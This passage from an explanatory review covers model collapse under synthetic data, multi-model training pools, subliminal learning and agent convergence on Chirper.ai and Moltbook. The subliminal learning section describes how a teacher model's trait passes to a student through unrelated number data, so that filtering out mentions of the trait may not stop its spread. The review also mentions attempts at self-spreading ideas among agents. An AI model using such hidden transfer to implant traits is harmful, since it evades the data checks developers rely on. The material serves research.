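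Accumulation also gives later models more text, so the researchers tried replacing the old data with increasing amounts of purely synthetic data. Performance still declined, though more slowly, so data volume alone does not explain the benefit of accumulation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories, so the experiment tests the value of keeping a fixed source, regardless of whether humans wrote it.

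A simple calculation shows why accumulation helps. Suppose each model estimates an average from equal batches of data, and random error in one batch has variance v. If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and the variance after t generations is tv. If the batches accumulate, the newest one makes up only 1/i of the data in generation i. Its error then adds only v/i², and the total stays below

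v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = (π²/6)v, or about 1.645v.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) gives the same limit for linear regression, however many generations follow. The argument also applies to the resampling model. With n = 100 and equal batches, expected H falls by no more than about 1.6% in total under accumulation, whereas it halves in 69 generations under replacement.

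This limit applies only to random error. A bias that recurs in each synthetic batch still builds up, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … slowly grows without limit. After 100 generations, the total shift is about 4.2 times the bias of one batch, compared with 99 times if each new batch replaces the old data. Keeping the original data therefore works better against random drift than against systematic drift. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image experiments, test error kept rising slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses tended to vanish from generated faces.

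Developers can also add fresh human data to every generation. In Gilestro's resampling model, the number of real samples matters more than their share of the training data. If each generation mixes m real samples with a much larger number of generated ones, H settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its original value. One real sample preserves two thirds of it, and ten preserve 95%. But a high H doesn't guarantee that any particular rare item survives. An item that occurs on average once in 10,000 real samples has only a 63% chance of appearing in a batch of 10,000.

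Old data can also become wrong. Suppose fresh text supplies 10% of all facts in each generation, models copy the rest perfectly, and 5% of facts change between generations. By Le's formula, the share of facts that a model has right settles at

0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.69.

### What counts as collapse

Much of the disagreement about model collapse comes from differing definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, an increase without limit and the loss of rare data. In one experiment with an image generator, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered it evidence that collapse had been avoided, since error had stopped rising.

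Schaeffer and colleagues also object that full replacement is unrealistic, since existing web data remains available after a model is trained. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) also treats accumulation as more realistic, but notes that developers can't reliably separate real data from synthetic data. Keeping an archive of old human text is therefore easier than making sure that newly collected text is human.

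*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows that in a linear model, even a small share of low-quality synthetic data eventually stops additional training data from reducing error. The lower limit on error grows with the square of the synthetic share, so raising that share from 1% to 10% multiplies the limit by 100. This finding is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, because error can stay bounded over generations and still be higher than with real data alone.

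Estimates of how much real data is enough also depend on the goal. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) concludes that later models stay close to the first one only if the amount of synthetic data is exponentially smaller than the amount of real data. Preserving most of the overall variety is a much weaker requirement, which Gilestro's ten real samples meet.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that total collapse would take far too long to matter. They estimate that the expected number of generations to collapse in the resampling model is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the starting distribution. This estimate works for two options but is too high for many options, because all n samples trace back to a single original after about 2n generations on average, leaving only one option. Their conclusion still holds because they put the available text at about a quadrillion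 tokens.

Rare content can disappear long before that. When a corpus is resampled at the same size, an item that occurs once has a 37% chance of being left out, however large the corpus is. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that models will lose some rare data but say it is unclear how much. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out that models can improve on common cases while getting worse on rare ones, so average test scores may not reveal the problem. The loss would also be uneven. *Position* (2026) notes that the languages and dialects of communities with little digital text often already have low probability in training data.

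### Several models that share a pool

When several models contribute to the training data, one model may preserve what another has lost. Hodel and West (2025) tested this in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, using groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 models. All started as copies of one pretrained model, either OPT-125m or GPT-2. The researchers divided the same Wikipedia text equally among the models, pooled their outputs after each round, shuffled the pool and divided it again for the next round of training.

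A single model performed best over the first few rounds because it had all the data. Over ten rounds, groups of four had the lowest average perplexity with both model families. Groups of 16 started badly, since each model had only a sixteenth of the text, but improved over time. With a 350-million-parameter version of OPT, the best group size over ten rounds was 16 instead of four. Replacing 10% of the generated text with original text reduced the differences between groups but hardly changed the best group size.

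The advantage of larger groups must come from how real networks learn, because random drift does not explain it. If four models each resample 25 items from a shared pool of 100, the pool's expected diversity falls by about 0.97% per generation, compared with 1% for one model that resamples all 100.

Hodel and West propose that a model learns more from other models' text than from its own. But dividing the text also gives each model less generated data to train on per round, which they say helps once that data has become harmful. They report that in further tests, neither training data size, the number of models nor overfitting could fully explain the results. The experiment measured how well models predicted human text, so it did not show that larger groups produced a wider range of ideas.

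The number of models matters less if they all lose the same things. Gilestro gives a formula for the chance that at least one of N models retains a rare item:

ρq + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − q)^N),

where q is each model's chance of retaining it and ρ is the correlation between models. With four models and q = 0.3, the chance is 76% if their losses are independent, but only 39% if the correlation is 0.8.

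Training on each other's outputs can also make different models more alike. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, fine-tuned three copies of OPT-350m on separate sets of science or mathematics questions. They then trained the models for 15 generations on various mixtures of original data and the models' pooled output. When half of the training data came from the pool, models improved on tasks that only the others had learned at first, so their performance on each task became more similar. For example, one model's loss on another's task fell from about 3 to about 2, matching the model first fine-tuned on that task.

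Whether models collapse can also depend on which models learn from which. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes five models, one of which never updates, while each of the others learns from those before it. None collapses, because they all receive information from a stable source. When a small change to the connections removes that source, all five collapse.

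### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait from text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud's team told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes became enthusiastic about cats too.

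Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another group later reproduced it in Gemma-3-4B-it. It occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights.

A short calculation shows why shared weights can matter. Suppose a small change in weights, δ, gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that records how each output on the unrelated prompts responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs on those prompts then differ from the starting model's by about Jδ. If the student has the starting weights, one small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes them by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

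δ · ηJᵀJδ = η|Jδ|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore does not move away from the teacher in this direction, and usually moves closer, whatever the prompts are about. If the two start from different weights, their outputs differ for many other reasons, and the argument no longer holds. It also does not guarantee that the trait itself will appear. When the trait comes from an instruction, as in the cat experiment, the argument applies only if the instruction acts like a small change in weights.

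*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes this transfer of traits to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. If this is right, training methods that update all the weights may not cause it. The results from OpenAI's models can't settle the question, because the company does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

### How a chance difference could spread

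Subliminal learning could allow a trait that arose by accident in training to outlast the model that first acquired it. Suppose a developer fine-tunes ten versions of one base model with different seeds, and one version happens to acquire an unusual preference. Later versions trained on that version's output may acquire the preference too. Removing every text that mentions the preference might not prevent this, because the remaining text could still transmit it.

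Models pretrained with different seeds have different starting weights, so this kind of transfer between them is less likely. But many models share an origin. Gilestro notes that most of the millions of models in public repositories are derived from a few foundation models.

The laboratory experiments do not show that such a trait can spread from one released model to another through ordinary web text. In the cat experiment, the student trained only on one teacher's output, whereas web text mixes the output of many models with human writing, which could dilute any trait.

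Model collapse also hasn't been documented outside the laboratory. The collapse experiments described here used language models with at most about 350 million parameters, far smaller than leading commercial models. Developers use model-written data, and Gilestro cites documented cases in which it made up over 98% of the data for alignment training. But Vu and colleagues found that reports on models published after 2023 no longer give specific details of their training data. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether similar answers from commercial models come from training on earlier models' output, from shared human data or from similar preference training.

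## What has been observed among agents on open platforms

Researchers can measure how alike agents become on public platforms, but finding out why is much harder there than in a laboratory. In a laboratory, researchers decide which messages each agent sees and can restart a population as often as they like. On a public platform, agents read different things, owners change their agents' instructions, and researchers cannot rerun events.

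### A year on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is a social network similar to X, but language models write all the posts. A person creates an agent by giving it a short "backstory". The agent then runs without further input, choosing from a list of actions such as posting, replying and following others. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) covers 7 million English posts by 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024.

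One study represented each agent by the average embedding of its posts. Agents in the same community of the follow network were 1.22 times as similar to each other as agents from different communities. Some of this similarity existed before the agents connected, because they tended to follow accounts that already resembled them.

Similarity between connected agents grew about sixfold over a year of connection. It also grew among 4,805 agents that had no backstory. Meanwhile, agents' posts became less like their backstories. Hashemi and Macy consider these results consistent with social influence but call their study descriptive, not causal.

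Other processes could produce the same growth. Agents can unfollow accounts, so the pairs that stay connected for a year may be those that were most alike from the start. A change in the platform's models would also shift all agents' writing together. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), another study of Chirper.ai, notes that the agents ran on a pool of models. Comparing connected with unconnected pairs over the same months would reveal a platform-wide shift.

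Averaging can also raise similarity when nobody's writing changes. If posts by two different agents have a mean similarity of s, and posts by the same agent have a mean similarity of w, the averages of n posts each have a similarity of about

s / (1/n + (1 − 1/n)w).

With s = 0.1 and w = 0.2, this is 0.10 for one post each, 0.36 for ten and 0.48 for a hundred. If agents with longer connections also have more posts in their averages, part of the sixfold growth could come from this effect.

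### Why similar agents can seem to influence one another

Homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to connect, can look like influence even if no agent reads another's posts. Suppose half of all agents have instructions to discuss cryptocurrency, and each agent follows one neighbour of its own kind. When a new coin appears, 60% of the cryptocurrency agents mention it, compared with 10% of the others. Among agents whose neighbour mentioned the coin, 53% also mention it, while only 25% of the rest do. A researcher who did not know about the two kinds of agent might conclude that a neighbour's post doubles the chance of a mention.

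Posting times do not distinguish influence from homophily, the tendency of similar agents to connect, because one agent in each pair will usually post first even without influence. Comparing only agents with the same instructions would solve this problem here, but those instructions are usually private. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Shalizi and Thomas that observational studies generally cannot separate homophily from influence.

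### Convergence in Moltbook's forums

Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes them every few hours to read, post, comment and vote. Li, Han and colleagues analyzed 3.1 million posts that about 179,000 agents made over 100 days.

The mean pairwise similarity of each week's posts rose significantly in 12 of the 42 forums measured on the site, fell significantly in eight and showed no clear trend in the other 22. Across all 42 forums together, posts became slightly more diverse, and the forums' vocabularies became less similar to one another.

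Agents that were active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks did not converge significantly, even in forums that converged as a whole. Newcomers' first posts were more similar to the forum they chose (0.47) than to another forum picked at random (0.34). Agents whose posts resembled their forum's also stayed slightly longer, an average of 3.69 weeks compared with 3.40. The study concludes that forums converge mainly because of which agents join and stay, and that individual agents adapt little.

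The evidence against adaptation is weaker than it looks. An agent that writes about passwords in a cybersecurity forum will match that forum better than a random forum, whatever the agent's style. It may also have read the forum before its first post. In the naming game, one remembered exchange could change a model's choice almost completely, so an agent might adapt within a single session. It would then show no convergence in later weeks, just like an agent that never adapts.

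*MoltNet* (2026) reports further signs of influence among 148,000 agents over one month. The agents' posts drifted from the characters described in their profiles and converged on the norms of their communities. Early hostile posts in a thread also tended to precede more conflict in the replies, although a divisive subject could cause both.

### Agents that stay different

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that Moltbook stayed diverse during its first weeks. The average embedding of each day's posts soon stopped changing, but individual posts remained dissimilar. Both can be true because averaging many posts cancels out most of their differences. If pairs of posts have a mean similarity of 0.1, the averages of two sets of 10,000 posts have a similarity of about 0.999. New words and phrases also kept replacing old ones.

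The researchers compared the first and second halves of each agent's posts, for agents with at least ten posts. Most agents changed only modestly and in unrelated directions. They moved away from the platform's average as often as towards it.

Li, Li and Zhou also tested whether commenting on a post changed what an agent wrote later. They compared the agent's 20 posts before the comment with its 20 posts after it. On average, the later posts were no closer than the earlier ones to the post it had commented on, and the results were much the same when they used random posts from the same day instead. Votes had no visible effect either, since agents moved no closer to their own highest-rated posts than they did when the researchers shuffled the ratings.

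These tests could miss brief influence. If only the first post after a comment moved 0.1 closer, the average over 20 posts would change by 0.005. The result is compatible with the finding on hostile threads, because agents may respond to a thread's tone without changing what they post elsewhere.

Owners are one source of differences between agents. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, matched 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' Twitter accounts and compared 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style. Agents' scores correlated with their owners' on 37 features, though no correlation exceeded 0.174. Agents' posts had a mean embedding similarity of 0.288 to their owners' tweets and 0.205 to random owners' tweets.

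When the researchers removed the 20% of agents with the most irregular posting times, a possible sign of human control, 32 of the 37 correlations remained significant. Owners can therefore add variety even though different models tend to give similar answers. The data cover only Moltbook's first week, so they cannot show how long these differences last.

### Where popular phrases came from

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) traced six popular themes through 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents. The themes included claims of consciousness and a joke religion about crustaceans. On average, 91% of the texts on these themes were new posts rather than replies. This suggests that agents or their owners mostly broadcast the themes, although an agent can also pick up an idea in one thread and start a new thread about it.

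One theme was the phrase "my human", which agents used for their owners. The phrase came from the platform's instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Many agents can therefore start using a phrase within days without copying one another. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) likewise traces patterns in Moltbook's posts to features of the OpenClaw software.

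Agents on Moltbook have less opportunity to learn from each other than agents in a long laboratory conversation. Ning Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and only about 1% of commenting links ran in both directions. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) looked for self-spreading ideas on Moltbook and found several attempts but no evidence of very successful spread.

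In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, describe an evaluation in which some 1,200 OpenAI agents shared a message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They report that about 700 of the agents joined the same course of action. Agents in one evaluation have much in common besides the messages they read, so these figures do not show how many would have done the same without the board.

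### Human prompting, spam and duplicated accounts

Owners can make their agents appear either influenced or stable. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners can use configuration files to set an agent's beliefs, topics and style. An owner who edits these files in response to a trend makes the agent seem to adapt, while one who sets strict rules may keep its posts the same whatever it reads.

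Ning Li tried to detect human prompting from the timing of posts. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li treated the 15.3% with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced.

These shares are uncertain because autonomous agents can also post irregularly. An agent that wakes at fixed intervals and posts with probability p each time has a ratio of √(1 − p), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts more than three quarters of the times it wakes. Outages can also raise the ratio. An agent with 19 gaps of four hours and one of 48 hours has a ratio of 1.55. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours during the study, so unless the calculation excluded that gap, it would have misclassified some agents that post regularly.

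None of the six themes started with a clearly autonomous agent. This is weak evidence that people started them, because six randomly chosen agents would include no autonomous ones 37% of the time.

Spam can make a platform look either more or less diverse. If a third of all posts copied one text and all other pairs had a similarity of 0.1, the overall mean similarity would be 0.2. Removing the copies would make the platform appear to diversify. But four accounts that wrote about 32% of comments in the early data, almost all on one day, made the platform look more diverse. The comments within each account had a mean similarity of 0.157, compared with 0.258 for ordinary accounts.

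Repeated posts can also distort topic counts. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found 413 posts with the same title, which its topic analysis split across four clusters, so a single campaign could look like several topics.

Duplicated accounts make samples look larger than they are. Ning Li cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have, or 88 agents each on average. If one owner's agents share instructions, their similarity is not evidence that they influenced each other, and they are not independent observations.

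### Comparisons that could identify a cause

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports an experiment that field researchers could adapt. Agents choose items one after another from a shared catalogue, and later agents see how often earlier ones recommended each item. The researchers repeat the process in separate populations and compare the results with those of agents that choose independently.

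The table shows what similar comparisons would reveal about a phrase that becomes popular on a platform.

| Cause | Agents without contact | Matched agents, half of which saw the phrase | Separate populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model's preference | Also use the phrase | Little difference between halves | The same phrase becomes common in most |
| Outside event | Start using it at about the same time | Little difference between halves | The same phrase spreads at about the same time |
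| Transmission with random drift | Rarely use it | Those that saw it use it more | Different phrases become common |
| Transmission with selection | Rarely use it | Those that saw it use it more | The same phrase usually wins, at different times |

A platform could test for transmission by showing a post to a random half of the agents that share a model and instructions. If 12% of the agents shown the post used a particular phrase from it the next day, compared with 5% of the other half, exposure would account for about 7 percentage points. Agents that saw the post might pass the phrase on to the others, which would shrink this difference. Randomly assigning whole forums instead of individual agents would reduce this problem if few agents read more than one forum.

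Researchers who do not control the platform could use the agents' schedules instead. Ning Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents occurred through recent posts with few votes, so an agent's chance of seeing a particular post probably depends partly on when the agent wakes. Researchers could compare agents that woke just before a post appeared with similar agents that woke just after. They would need a log of what each agent read, because posts, comments and votes record only the agents' visible responses.
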